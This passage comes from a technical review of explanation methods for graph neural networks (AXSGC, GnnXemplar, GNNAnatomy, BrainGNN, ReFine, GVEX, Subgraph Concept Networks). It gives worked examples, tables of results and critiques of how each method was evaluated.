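Xuanyuan and colleagues check whether individual neurons detect concepts that a person could name. They build these concepts by combining simple properties of a node, such as being an oxygen atom or being next to a nitrogen, with "and", "or" and "not". For each neuron, they search for the concept whose nodes best match the nodes where the neuron is active. The score is the overlap between these two sets of nodes divided by their union, multiplied by the share of the neuron's total activation that falls on the concept's nodes.

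Suppose a neuron is active at ten atoms, the concept is true of eight, and six atoms are in both sets. The overlap is 6/12 = 0.5. If those six atoms account for 90% of the neuron's activation, the score is 0.45.

In a GNN trained on MUTAG, one neuron matched the NO2 concept with a score of 0.93, and at least two others detected nearly the same concept. Neurons that detected carbon rings typically contributed much more to the final prediction, which makes sense because every molecule in the dataset is a nitro compound. In a GNN that classified IMDB networks as action or romance, many neurons had a perfect score of 1. One was active at actors with no more than seven connections and pointed to action, while another was active at actors with no more than five and pointed to romance.

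The most important neurons are not the easiest to name. On MUTAG and a set of Reddit discussions, they typically scored around 0.5 for how closely the named concept matched the neuron's behaviour. Xuanyuan and colleagues consider this good enough for an explanation, but at that score the concept and the behaviour still differ substantially. Training for longer made the neurons harder to interpret, even when it didn't improve accuracy. On MUTAG, a GNN trained for 100 rounds had the same test accuracy as one trained for 400, but its neurons were much easier to name.

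For a class-level explanation, the method lists the neurons that raise the class's score, along with their concepts. The list doesn't specify which combination of neurons is enough for a prediction, so it is not a rule. The user also has to supply the simple properties in advance, and the search can't find concepts that depend on properties the user left out.

### AXSGC: from guaranteed explanations to class rules

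None of the methods above can guarantee that its explanations determine the GNN's output. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, begin with instance-level explanations that do have such a guarantee. Their method, AXSGC, works only for Simple Graph Convolution (SGC), a GNN without the non-linear functions between layers. In an SGC with $K$ layers, the score of class $c$ for node $v$ is a plain sum:

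$$\text{score}(v, c) = \sum_{u,j} (\hat{A}^K)_{vu}\, \Theta_{jc}\, X_{uj}$$

Here $X_{uj}$ is 1 if node $u$ has feature $j$ and 0 otherwise, $(\hat{A}^K)_{vu}$ measures how strongly $u$ influences $v$, and $\Theta_{jc}$ is the weight of feature $j$ for class $c$. In Cora, a standard dataset, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, the features are words and the classes are seven research topics. The presence of a word in a nearby paper therefore raises or lowers the predicted topic's lead over every other topic by a fixed amount for each.

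AXSGC looks for a set of word occurrences that guarantees the prediction, whether the other occurrences are kept or removed. It starts with all of them and tries dropping each in turn. It tests each remaining set in the worst case, where every helpful word outside the set is removed and every harmful one stays. If the predicted topic still scores highest, the dropped occurrence was unnecessary.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there is one rival topic and four words contribute +3, +2, +1 and −1.5 to the lead. AXSGC can drop the words worth +1 and −1.5, which leaves a worst-case lead of 3 + 2 − 1.5 = 3.5. It can then drop the word worth +2, which leaves a worst-case lead of 1.5, but it can't drop the word worth +3, because the worst-case lead would become −1.5. The explanation is the single word worth +3. If AXSGC had tried to drop that word first, it would have ended with the word worth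 +2 instead. The explanation contains no unnecessary words, but it is not the only such explanation, and in general it may not be the shortest. The guarantee covers only deleting words, so adding a new one could still change the prediction.

These explanations can be long. On Cora, the median is 32 word occurrences and the longest is 2,426. On PubMed, a larger citation network, the median is 292.

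To get class rules, AXSGC uses conditions that identify papers by their distance from the node, not individually. Each condition has the form "word $j$ appears in this node's explanation, at a paper $k$ citations away". A decision tree with at most 12 levels learns to predict SGC's output from these conditions, and each path through the tree becomes a rule. On BA-Shapes, the features encode each node's number of neighbours. One rule assigns a node to the base network if its explanation includes its own high number of neighbours and doesn't include an adjacent node with exactly two neighbours. This rule applies to 280 of the 700 nodes.

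Cavalcante and Rocha compared AXSGC with LogicXGNN on the same SGC models, with the same limit on tree depth. The last column gives the share of all nodes to which the ten broadest rules apply.

| Dataset | Method | Rule fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule | Top ten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | AXSGC | 100% | 6 | 2.5 | 100% |
| BA-Shapes | LogicXGNN | 100% | 4 | 1.8 | 100% |
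| Cora | AXSGC | 90.7% | 77 | 8.1 | 79.8% |
| Cora | LogicXGNN | 78.6% | 318 | 9.4 | 34.6% |
| Citeseer | AXSGC | 83.5% | 72 | 9.5 | 85.5% |
| Citeseer | LogicXGNN | 76.6% | 445 | 9.6 | 20.4% |
| PubMed | AXSGC | 99.9% | 31 | 4.2 | 98.8% |
| PubMed | LogicXGNN | 69.7% | 153 | 7.6 | 53.4% |

AXSGC needed far fewer rules on the three citation networks, though 77 rules with eight conditions each still leave about 620 conditions to read. The PubMed result needs caution because SGC's reported accuracy is 99.9% there, compared with 74.4% on Cora and 61.7% on Citeseer, and such models usually score much lower on PubMed. LogicXGNN was also tested outside its main setting, since its paper only sketches how to apply it to single nodes.

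The guarantee for the explanations does not extend to the rules derived from them. A rule combines a few words from many explanations, and those words are not guaranteed to determine the prediction for any one node. On Cora, the rules and SGC give different predictions for 9.3% of test nodes. Cavalcante and Rocha acknowledge that the rules have no certificate and are supported only by measured fidelity.

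I think a more serious problem is that the conditions already contain information about the answer. A word can stay in an explanation only if it favours the predicted class over at least one rival, because AXSGC can always drop a word that doesn't. With only two classes, every word in the explanation would favour SGC's prediction, and a rule with a single word could never be wrong. Cora has seven classes, so the leak is only partial, but it probably accounts for some of AXSGC's advantage. LogicXGNN's conditions don't depend on an explanation of the predicted class.

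It also means that nobody can apply an AXSGC rule to a new paper without first running SGC and explaining its prediction, which removes much of a rule's appeal. A fairer test would use conditions on the words present at each distance, whether or not they appear in the explanation.

Cavalcante and Rocha suggest extending AXSGC to other GNNs by first training an SGC to imitate them. The guarantee would then apply to the SGC, not to the GNN it imitates.

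### The cost of matching, and patterns that never recur

Checking a rule requires finding a subgraph inside a larger graph, which can take time that grows exponentially with size. Geng and colleagues limited these searches to ten minutes per graph, and a few graphs exceeded the limit. Building the rules is slow too. On a collection of 203,088 Reddit discussions, neither GLGExplainer nor GraphTrail finished within 12 hours, while LogicXGNN took a little over an hour.

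LogicXGNN saves time by comparing shape codes, but each code covers a node's whole surroundings and has to match exactly. In a three-layer GNN, the nitrogen of a nitro group has a different code on a five-atom ring than on a six-atom ring. LogicXGNN therefore needs two predicates for what a chemist would see as the same nitro group.

This matters more in large networks with detailed features. *GnnXemplar* argues that methods based on recurring motifs break down there because subgraphs seldom repeat. Cora records which of 1,433 words each paper contains, so two papers almost never have the same neighbourhood with the same words in it. LogicXGNN leaves the words out of its shape codes, but its ten broadest rules still reach only about a third of the papers. AXSGC's rules reach more papers, partly because they ignore shape. A rule might require "neural" one citation away and "genetic" two citations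 away, but it can't specify whether the paper containing "neural" cites the one containing "genetic".

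## The case for explaining groups within a class

A GNN can put inputs in the same class for different reasons. In the invented example of 200 molecules, those reasons are nitro groups and amines. A single prototype would probably show only the nitro group, while good instance-level explanations would highlight the amine in 30 molecules, but as 30 separate findings. The argument for group-level explanations is that the chemist needs to know there are two common reasons and which molecules each applies to.

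A rule such as "nitro or amine" can also express two reasons, but somebody has to find both patterns first. Group-level methods usually start by collecting inputs that the GNN treats alike and then look for a description, so they don't need an exact subgraph to recur.

Saha and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Certified Evaluation of Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, built a dataset in which any single explanation misses part of a class. Each graph in one class contains either stars or "lollipops" (a tight cluster of nodes with a tail), and each graph in the other contains either grids or trees. They compared explanations that showed only one of a class's two shapes with explanations that showed both. The GNN gave the two sets similar class scores, but far more of the class's graphs had a vector close to at least one explanation in the set with both shapes. Explanations can therefore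 get a high class score while leaving out part of the class. The experiment can't show how common this problem is, because the researchers planted both shapes themselves.

### GNNAnatomy: counting small shapes

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GNNAnatomy*, make three objections to earlier class-level methods:

- Methods such as XGNN look for a graph with the highest possible class probability. The GNN may have learned some real graphs only partially and give them a probability of, say, 0.6. The highest-scoring graph may look nothing like these.
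- Most methods give one explanation per class, even though graphs in the same class can have very different structures.
- The usual evidence for an explanation is its class probability, which doesn't test whether real predictions depend on it. Some methods also use a second neural network to generate the explanation, so the user has to trust two black boxes.

The second objection holds for XGNN and GNNInterpreter, its main targets. It holds less well for PAGE, which returns one prototype per cluster, and for GLGExplainer, whose formulas can combine several patterns.

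GNNAnatomy describes each graph by its graphlets, which are small connected shapes. There are two possible shapes with three nodes, six with four and 21 with five, for a total of 29. Six-node shapes would add another 112, which Lu and colleagues consider too many for a person to compare. For each graphlet $g_k$, the method computes a relative frequency:

$$f_k(G) = \frac{\text{copies of } g_k \text{ in } G}{\text{connected subgraphs of } G \text{ with as many nodes as } g_k}$$

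For example, the five-node house contains seven connected sets of three nodes. Six are chains and one is a triangle, so the triangle's frequency is 1/7, or 0.14. In a five-node ring, all five sets are chains, so the triangle's frequency is zero. To save time, GNNAnatomy splits large graphs into communities and counts only within each one, so it misses shapes that cross a boundary.

The method then trains a simple "student" model to reproduce the GNN's probabilities from these frequencies. The student's score for class $c$ is a weighted sum,

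$$\text{score}_c(G) = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{29} w_{kc}\, f_k(G)$$

and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The student learns from every graph, including those about which the GNN is unsure, which is how Lu and colleagues answer their first objection. The explanation for a class is the graphlet that contributes most to the class's score.

For a finer explanation, the user selects a subset of graphs by drawing a loop around points on a map. Each point represents a graph. Its horizontal position summarises the graph's vector in the GNN, and its vertical position summarises the graph's graphlet frequencies. GNNAnatomy then ranks the graphlets by how strongly they separate the two classes within that subset. A subset usually contains graphs from both classes, so the explanation describes how the classes differ there, whereas a prototype describes a single class.

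### What GNNAnatomy found in three datasets

An early version of GNNAnatomy, which used a more complex student and ranked graphlets by their correlation with the GNN's output, provides the clearest numbers. On BA-2Motifs, where each graph contains a house or a five-node ring, the GNN classified the graphs perfectly. The triangle's frequency correlated at 0.79 with the GNN's probability, and removing the triangle lowered the confidence for house graphs by 0.31 on average. Lu and colleagues conclude that the GNN needs only the triangle, not the whole house, and warn that it might classify any graph with a triangle as a house. They used the whole dataset here, so this is in effect a class-level explanation.

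The 0.31 is a fall in the student's confidence, not the GNN's. Lu and colleagues set the triangle's frequency to zero in the student's input and adjusted the frequencies of related shapes. To check this shortcut, they removed rings from real MUTAG molecules and ran the GNN on the results. The GNN's probabilities and the student's had an average cosine similarity of 0.94. Probabilities this similar can still lead to opposite labels, as (0.58, 0.42) and (0.42, 0.58) do with a similarity of 0.95. The later version avoids the problem by removing edges from the graphs and measuring the change in the GNN's confidence.

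The main example of explaining subsets uses Reddit-Binary, a set of 2,000 discussion threads. Nodes are users, edges are replies, and the GNN classifies each thread as question-and-answer or general discussion. Lu and colleagues first selected threads whose structure differed clearly between the classes. The top graphlet was a star with an extra branch, which is common in discussions, where people reply to replies. Removing it lowered the GNN's confidence for discussion threads and raised it for the question-and-answer threads that contained unusually many of these stars.

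They then selected threads with similar structures in both classes. A different graphlet ranked highest, with a correlation of 0.67. It fits question-and-answer threads in which a couple of central users exchange replies with everyone else. Lu and colleagues infer that the GNN uses branching to classify most threads, and the second pattern for those that branching can't separate.

There is a simpler explanation for the change in ranking. Suppose the GNN scored every thread as $2a + b$, where $a$ measures branching and $b$ measures the second pattern. Among threads with similar branching, $a$ hardly varies, so $b$ would correlate more strongly with the score. The top graphlet would change between subsets even though the GNN used the same formula for all of them. The linear student in the later version is an example, because it applies one set of weights to every graph.

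The subset explanations could still be useful. A chemist may want to know which molecules the GNN classifies as mutagenic because of a nitro group and which because of an amine, even if the GNN uses the same sum for both predictions. But to show that the GNN relies on different patterns in different subsets, one would have to remove each pattern from both subsets and compare the effects.

Graphlets also leave out node features. On MUTAG, the later version found a six-node ring together with a shape that Lu and colleagues identify as NO2 or NH2. The graphlet doesn't show which atoms are nitrogen or oxygen, so the researchers relied on their knowledge of chemistry to identify the shape.

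### GnnXemplar: a rule for each representative node

GnnXemplar applies the idea to node classification in large networks, and it chooses the groups automatically. It draws on exemplar theory in psychology, according to which people categorise a new thing by comparing it with typical examples they remember. Here an exemplar is a real node whose vector is close to those of many other nodes with the same predicted class. The method has six steps:

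1. For each training node, list the five nodes of the same predicted class whose vectors are closest to its own.
2. Reverse the lists. A node's reverse neighbours are all the nodes that have it on their lists.
3. Choose the node with the most reverse neighbours as the first exemplar. Then keep adding the node that brings in the most new ones, until the exemplars together reach 95% of the nodes. This greedy procedure has a proven minimum performance.
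4. For each exemplar, give a large language model a sample of its reverse neighbours and a sample of other nodes. Ask the model to write a short Python function that returns true for the first sample and false for the second.
5. Run the function, show the language model the nodes it got wrong, and ask for a revision. Stop at 95% accuracy or after five rounds.
6. Translate the function into plain English, and join the rules for all of a class's exemplars with "or".

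Suppose node A has 40 reverse neighbours. Node B has 35 and shares 30 of them with A, while node C has 25 and shares none with A. After choosing A, the method would choose C, because C adds 25 new nodes and B adds only five. Counting only new nodes keeps the exemplars from all coming from the same crowded region.

The language model receives the exemplar's features, the share of each predicted class among its neighbours at each distance, and the average difference between its features and those of the nodes at each distance. This summary replaces the full neighbourhood, which may include thousands of nodes, and its length doesn't depend on the number of neighbours.

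Running the function matters because the language model can suggest bad revisions. *GnnXemplar* includes an example from Questions, a network of users on a question-and-answer site where the GNN predicts who will stop being active. The first function accepted only 46% of the reverse neighbours, though it correctly rejected all the other nodes. The language model's main suggestion was to require at least 70% of a user's neighbours to be inactive, up from 50%, but a stricter condition can't recover wrongly rejected nodes. The next round of testing would show that the change hadn't helped. When the researchers skipped the revisions and used the model's first answer, rule fidelity was lower and more variable on every dataset.

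The finished explanations are easy to read. On a version of the Cora citation network, a paper fits the explanation for the topic "Rule Learning" if it mentions terms such as "inductive logic programming" or if most of its citation neighbours belong to Rule Learning.

That explanation combines the rules for two exemplars, and in code the rules are nearly the same. Each accepts a paper if it contains one of a few keywords or if enough of its neighbours are in Rule Learning. The first requires more than 80% of the neighbours at both one and two citations' distance, and the second requires more than 70% at one and 50% at two. Any paper that meets the first requirement on neighbours therefore meets the second too. A reader wouldn't find two distinct reasons in these rules, even though the two exemplars may be far apart in the GNN's vector space. The plain-English version merges the rules into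 one sentence, so it no longer distinguishes the groups.

The rules also explain some predictions by other predictions, because they use the classes that the GNN assigned to a node's neighbours. On BA-Shapes, the rule for the tip of a house requires two neighbours in the "middle" class, and the rule for the middle requires one neighbour in the "tip" class. Both rules may be accurate, but each depends on the other, and neither can be applied until the GNN has classified the neighbours.

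### How well the rules match the GNN

*GnnXemplar* reports rule fidelity of 0.78 to 0.93 on eight datasets. For comparison, the researchers adapted three methods designed for classifying whole graphs: GNNInterpreter, GLGExplainer and the neuron-based method of Xuanyuan and colleagues. They did this by treating each node's neighbourhood as a separate graph.

| Dataset | Rule fidelity | Rule precision | Coverage | Best adapted method's fidelity |
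|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (TAGCora) | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Citeseer | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| WikiCS | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.58 | no result |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.67 | no result |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Questions | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.81 | no result |
| Minesweeper | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The adapted methods often failed to produce usable results. GNNInterpreter gave results on only three datasets, because its subgraphs can't be matched when nodes have continuous features. The neuron-based method ran out of memory on three datasets. GLGExplainer ran out of memory on three, found no formula on three others, and scored 0.22 and 0.30 on the remaining two.

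The paper doesn't state how the researchers sampled the test nodes, but the repeated 0.50 suggests that they tested each class on a sample in which half the nodes belonged to the class. On Citeseer, GNNInterpreter's rules had a coverage of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50. A rule that accepts every node would get these scores on such a sample. Citeseer has six classes, so an average class should contain only about a sixth of the nodes. GnnXemplar's scores also imply a share close to one half on seven of the eight datasets.

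On a balanced sample, a useless rule scores 0.50, so the adapted methods that did run had learned almost nothing. Balanced sampling is reasonable for small classes, but it makes the precision figures higher than they would be on the whole network.

Suppose the GNN divides 700 papers equally among Cora's seven topics. The scores in the table imply that an average rule accepts 82 of the 100 papers on its topic and about 14.5% of the other 600, or 87 papers. Its precision would then be 0.49 instead of 0.85, so about half the papers a user found with it would be ones the GNN assigns to other topics. Its rule fidelity would be 0.85, while a rule that rejected every paper would score 0.86.

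For the same reason, one can't compare GnnXemplar's 0.83 on Cora with the 90.7% that Cavalcante and Rocha report for AXSGC. Their rules had to distinguish among all seven topics and explained a different, simpler model.

The coverage figures for WikiCS and ogbn-arxiv suggest that the method loses information when it describes what the nodes in a group have in common, which seems to be harder than finding representative nodes. The exemplars reach 95% of the training nodes by design, but the rules for WikiCS apply to only 58% of the test nodes in the class.

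### BrainGNN: training patients to share an explanation

GNNAnatomy and GnnXemplar look for groups in a trained model. *BrainGNN* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) instead influences how similar the explanations for different patients will be during training. Each patient's brain scan becomes a graph whose nodes are brain regions. The GNN scores each region, and a pooling layer keeps the highest-scoring regions, which serve as the explanation of the patient's prediction.

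According to *Multi-view united transformer block of graph attention network based autism spectrum disorder*, which summarises the method, BrainGNN's loss includes a group-level consistency term and allows for either individual or group patterns. *Pooling Regularized Graph Neural Network for fMRI Biomarker Analysis* (2020), an earlier paper by BrainGNN's lead author, defines a term of the same name. If a training batch contains $M_c$ patients of class $c$, and $s_i$ is the list of region scores for patient $i$, the term is

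$$L_{GLC}^{c} = \frac{1}{M_c^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M_c}\sum_{j=1}^{M_c} \lVert s_i - s_j \rVert^2$$

(The paper prints the distance without the square, but the matrix form it gives for the same loss requires one.)

Suppose three patients have the same diagnosis, and each has scores for two brain regions. Two of the patients have scores of (0.9, 0.1) and the third has (0.1, 0.9). The squared distance between the third patient and either of the others is 1.28. Each of these two pairs counts twice, so the loss is 4 × 1.28 / 9 = 0.57. If the third patient's scores changed to (0.9, 0.1), the loss would be zero.

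The term's weight in the total loss therefore controls the level of the explanation. With a weight of zero, nothing discourages the GNN from selecting different regions for different patients. As the weight grows, the GNN has to select similar regions for patients with the same diagnosis unless selecting different ones improves its predictions enough to offset the penalty. The 2020 paper applies the term only to the first pooling layer, because later layers may contain different regions for different patients. The term also depends on every graph having the same nodes, whereas the atoms of two molecules have no fixed correspondence.

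This loss treats all patients of a class in the batch as one "group", so by the definitions used here its explanations lie between the instance level and the class level. It doesn't separate smaller groups within the class, and it makes them harder to find. If a condition had two subtypes that affected different regions, a large weight on the loss term would push the GNN to ignore the difference. If the selected regions agree across patients, that may only show that the penalty worked. It would be more informative to train the GNN with several weights and check whether accuracy falls as the patients' scores become more alike.

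### What the groups depend on

The quality of groups based on a GNN's vectors depends on how well the vectors reflect the reasons for each classification. The last layer of a GNN has to separate the classes, but it doesn't have to distinguish between different reasons for the same class, so nitro compounds and amines could end up with almost identical vectors. No method that groups by distance would then separate them. Conversely, if the readout adds up the atoms' vectors, a nitro compound with ten atoms may be far from one with 50, even if the GNN classifies both as mutagenic because of the nitro group.

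*GnnXemplar* provides some evidence that the vectors contain useful information. Its rule fidelity dropped noticeably when random nodes replaced the chosen exemplars. This shows that the choice of exemplars matters, but not that each exemplar represents a separate reason.

The choice of distance measure also affects the groups. Among the vectors (1, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 2), the closest to (1, 1) is (1, 2) by straight-line distance, but (3, 3) by angle, because it points in the same direction. GnnXemplar uses straight-line distance and PAGE uses a measure that adjusts for the shape of each cluster, and either could be right for a particular GNN.

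The user always sets the number of groups, directly or indirectly. PAGE requires the number itself, while GnnXemplar requires the number of neighbours on each list, $k$, and the share of nodes that the exemplars must reach. On WikiCS, rule fidelity was 0.72 with $k = 1$, 0.78 with $k = 5$ and 0.69 with $k = 100$. On Questions, it fell from 0.92 to 0.86 between $k = 5$ and $k = 100$. These differences are moderate, but the number of reasons a reader sees still depends partly on the settings. With $k = 5$, the groups of reverse neighbours average only five nodes, although popular nodes have many more. Even if every exemplar had 50 reverse neighbours, reaching 95% of a class of 1,000 nodes would take at least 19 rules.

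GNNAnatomy has the user choose the groups, which carries a different risk. The user can see the classes on the map and try subsets until an explanation looks convincing. With 29 graphlets, some will correlate with the GNN's output by chance in a small subset. If the graphlets were independent and each had a 5% chance of passing a significance test by accident, at least one would pass in 77% of subsets. Graphlet frequencies are related, so the true figure is probably lower, but trying many subsets would raise the overall chance of finding an accidental correlation.

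Researchers' expectations can also affect an explanation through the list of shapes. In the early version's MUTAG study, Lu and colleagues added a six-node ring to the list because chemists had already linked it to mutagenicity, and it became the top-ranked graphlet, with a correlation of 0.68. But the ring was relatively less frequent in mutagenic molecules, which seems to contradict the chemistry. They then built artificial graphs with one to seven rings and found that adding rings lowers the relative frequency, because the rest of the graph grows too. They concluded that the GNN distinguishes the classes by the number of fused rings. However, molecules with more fused rings are also larger, so the GNN could be responding to size.

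A simple safeguard would be to choose the subset and its explanation using half of the graphs, then test the explanation on graphs in the other half that fall in the same region of the map. Comparing the explanation with the best graphlet from each of many random subsets of the same size would also show how strong a correlation to expect from the search alone.

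## The case for computing two levels together

An explanation found by searching through many candidates needs an independent check, and an explanation of the same GNN at another level might provide one. Explanations of a molecule and of its class answer different questions, but they describe the same model, so they should be consistent. If, according to the class explanation, nitro groups account for most mutagenic predictions, then the explanations of most of those molecules should include a nitro group. If they highlight chlorine instead, the explanation on at least one level is wrong or incomplete.

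Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Multi-Grained Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that neither level is adequate alone. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, base their case on what an analyst would do next. A chemist who learns which part of a compound led the GNN to classify it as mutagenic may want to find every other compound with that structure, including those the GNN classifies as harmless, and that requires a pattern to search for.

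Both papers derive one level of explanation from the other. Wang and colleagues start with the class and adapt the result to a single input, while Chen and colleagues start with single inputs and summarise them.

### ReFine: from the class to the input

ReFine, by Wang and colleagues, has a separate mask generator for each class. Each generator works like PGExplainer's single network, except that it learns its own node vectors from the graphs that the GNN assigns to its class.

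Pre-training adjusts the generators to minimise $L_1 + \gamma L_{\text{cts}}$, where

$$L_1 = -\mathbb{E}\sum_{c} p_c(G)\,\log p_c(G_{\text{att}})$$

$$L_{\text{cts}} = \mathbb{E}\left[s \cdot \log\left(1 + e^{h_1 \cdot h_2}\right)\right]$$

Here $p_c$ is the GNN's probability for class $c$, and $G_{\text{att}}$ is the graph with its edges weighted by the mask. $L_1$ is small when the GNN gives the masked graph the same probabilities as the full graph.

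$L_{\text{cts}}$ is a contrastive loss that compares pairs of masked graphs, using the generators' vectors for them, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The sign of each pair's contribution is set by $s$, which is −1 if the GNN puts both graphs in the same class and +1 if it doesn't. For example, a pair with $h_1 \cdot h_2 = 2$ contributes −2.13 within a class and +2.13 across classes. Training makes masked graphs more alike within a class and less alike across classes. ReFine also uses GNNExplainer's penalties on the mask's size and on intermediate weights.

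Fine-tuning then adapts the generator to the single graph that the user wants to explain. Its purpose is to find edges that work together. Two nitrogen–oxygen bonds from one nitro group, for example, are better evidence of mutagenicity than one bond from each of two groups. ReFine samples a fixed number of edges according to their probabilities and minimises

$$L_2 = -\mathbb{E}\sum_{c} p_c(G)\,\log p_c(G_{\text{exp}})$$

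where $G_{\text{exp}}$ contains only the sampled edges. This takes about 20 steps on average. Fine-tuning took 0.82 seconds for a molecule from Mutagenicity, compared with 2.03 seconds for GNNExplainer and 0.03 for PGExplainer.

### What fine-tuning adds

Wang and colleagues tested ReFine with and without fine-tuning. They kept the top 10% of edges, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and recorded how often the GNN still gave its original label. The area under the resulting accuracy curve measures whether explanations are sufficient, but not whether they are necessary.

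VG-5 contains graphs of the objects in photographs, and the GNN sorts these graphs into five types of scene. In MNIST, each graph represents the patches of a handwritten digit. In BA-3motif, the class depends on whether the graph contains a planted house, ring or grid.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | ReFine without fine-tuning | ReFine with fine-tuning | Gain from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.895 | 0.945 | 0.955 | 0.010 |
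| VG-5 | 0.895 | 0.906 | 0.914 | 0.008 |
| MNIST | 0.535 | 0.587 | 0.636 | 0.049 |
| BA-3motif | 0.528 | 0.616 | 0.630 | 0.014 |

Fine-tuning on each input graph adds little except on MNIST. Even without it, ReFine beats GNNExplainer, which optimises a new mask for every graph. The contrastive loss matters more than fine-tuning on three of the four datasets. Removing this loss from the version without fine-tuning lowers the score by 0.057 on Mutagenicity, 0.015 on VG-5, 0.061 on MNIST and 0.006 on BA-3motif.

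Wang and colleagues suggest that the rich node features in Mutagenicity and VG-5 let pre-training capture most of what matters, which leaves little for fine-tuning to improve. On MNIST, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 41.4% to 71.4% with 40% of the edges and from 61.4% to 82.0% with 60%. If the area is a simple average over the ten sizes, these two gains account for all of the 0.049, and fine-tuning brought no net improvement at the other sizes.

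Even the small gains may not come from adapting to the input, because the fine-tuned version also samples edges as a set and can optimise for the exact number requested, while the other version ranks the edges once and takes the top ones. A cleaner test would be to add the sampling step to pre-training and compare the two versions again. The Mutagenicity result also comes from an unusual GNN, whose reported test accuracy is 100%. Other GNNs typically reach about 80% on these molecules.

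### Training on a class without explaining it

It would be easy to read the 0.945 on Mutagenicity as the score of a class-level explanation. But ReFine without fine-tuning still draws a different mask for each molecule, so its explanations are instance-level. Only its training is at the level of the class. The two can differ in either direction:

| Method | What it fits to | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
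| GNNExplainer's masks | One input | One input |
| GNNExplainer's prototypes | One input at a time, then combined | A class |
| PGExplainer | Many inputs of all classes | One input |
| ReFine without fine-tuning | The inputs of each class | One input |
| ReFine with fine-tuning | The inputs of each class, then one input | One input |
| XGNN | The score of a class | A class |

The ablation therefore shows that knowledge of a class helps explain its members. Wang and colleagues did not test whether one pattern could replace the separate explanations.

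ReFine stores what it learns about a class in the weights of its generators, which a chemist can't read. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can hardly turn this knowledge into a structure like those XGNN produces. They can only look for regularities in the masks. For the digit 8, for instance, the masks highlighted edges in the background more than edges on the digit. ReFine thus uses both the class and instance levels but returns only instance-level masks, so there is no class-level explanation to compare them with.

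### GVEX: from inputs to patterns

GVEX, the method of Chen and colleagues, returns both levels. The lower level contains a subgraph of each graph that the GNN assigns to the class. The GNN must give this subgraph the same label as the whole graph, and it must give the rest of the graph a different label. The upper level is a set of patterns that together cover every node in the subgraphs.

To build the lower tier, GVEX adds one node at a time, choosing the node that most increases

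$$\frac{I(V_s) + \gamma D(V_s)}{|V|}$$

where $V_s$ is the set of chosen nodes and $|V|$ is the number of nodes in the graph. $I$ counts the nodes whose final vectors would change by more than a threshold share if the features of a chosen node changed. $D$ counts the nodes whose vectors are close to those of the influenced nodes. For example, if the chosen atoms in a 30-atom molecule influence 12 atoms, 18 atoms have vectors close to those 12, and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the score is (12 + 9)/30 = 0.70.

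Finding the best explanation is computationally hard, even compared with NP-hard problems. But adding a node never brings more benefit than adding it earlier would have, and Chen and colleagues use this property to prove that their method reaches at least half of the best possible score. A faster version processes nodes as they arrive and guarantees at least a quarter of the best score for the data processed so far.

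These guarantees cover influence and diversity, but not fidelity. The score doesn't depend on the class, so atoms could influence most of a molecule's vectors without affecting whether the GNN classifies it as mutagenic. The two conditions on the subgraph connect the explanation to the prediction. As printed, the algorithm applies both conditions every time it adds a node, starting from an empty set. The GNN would then have to classify the first atom by itself as mutagenic and the rest of the molecule as nonmutagenic. Few atoms could meet both conditions, so the working code is presumably less strict.

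GVEX builds the upper tier by finding recurring patterns in the subgraphs and choosing a set that covers all the nodes while missing few edges. In one 15-atom example, a nitro pattern matches three times and covers nine atoms, and a carbon ring covers the other six. The patterns miss three bonds, which must be those attaching the nitro groups to the ring. The patterns would show a chemist that the groups are present but not how they connect.

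Chen and colleagues compared GVEX with GNNExplainer, SubgraphX and two other explainers. GVEX had the best fidelity minus on every dataset tested for fidelity, and the best fidelity plus on all of them except Mutagenicity. It was also 10 to 100 times faster. GVEX took about eight hours to run on 100,000 molecules, while each of the other methods took more than 24.

The patterns contained over 95% fewer nodes and edges than the subgraphs they summarised. On Mutagenicity, they missed between 1.43% and 2.10% of the edges, depending on the maximum size of the subgraphs. In a case study of one mutagen, GVEX isolated the nitro group, which GNNExplainer included in a 14-atom explanation.

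All the fidelity results are for the subgraphs. Chen and colleagues scored the patterns only on how well they compress the subgraphs, and a pattern can compress them well without distinguishing the classes. In their opening example, the patterns for molecules that the GNN calls non-mutagenic are structures that experts associate with mutagenicity.

The two tiers also agree by construction, but full node coverage alone doesn't show that the patterns are informative. Single-atom patterns for carbon, nitrogen and oxygen would cover every node in a subgraph made of those elements, although the penalty for missing edges discourages that choice.

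### Subgraph Concept Networks: three levels in one model

Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *Subgraph Concept Networks*, build the levels into the GNN itself. Their self-explainable GNN, the Subgraph Concept Network (SCN), works in four steps:

1. Compute a vector for each node by message passing, and turn it into a short code. Nodes with the same code share a node concept.
2. Give each node a probability of belonging to each of $K$ clusters, which serve as subgraphs. Then run message passing again for each cluster, weighting the nodes and edges by their membership.
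3. Average the node vectors in each cluster to get one vector per subgraph, and turn it into a code for the subgraph's concept.
4. Give each subgraph an importance score between 0 and 1. The list of $K$ scores becomes the graph's concept, from which a simple final layer predicts the class.

In a molecule, a node concept might be the hydrogen of an NH2 group. Users can look at the subgraphs of one input, or at inputs whose subgraphs share a concept.

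Training reduces the classification error along with four other losses. Three of these encourage each node to belong mainly to one cluster, connected nodes to share a cluster, and the model to use all the clusters. The fourth, a consistency loss, encourages similar nodes in different graphs to join the same cluster. The consistency loss is necessary because SCN's final layer receives the cluster scores in a fixed order. If cluster 3 contained the nitro group in one molecule and a carbon ring in another, its score would have no stable meaning.

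SCN classified 80.5% of Mutagenicity molecules correctly, compared with 78.4% for GIP, a GNN with learned prototypes. On Grid-House, where a graph is positive if it contains a grid or a house but not both, SCN reached 89.5% and GIP 100%.

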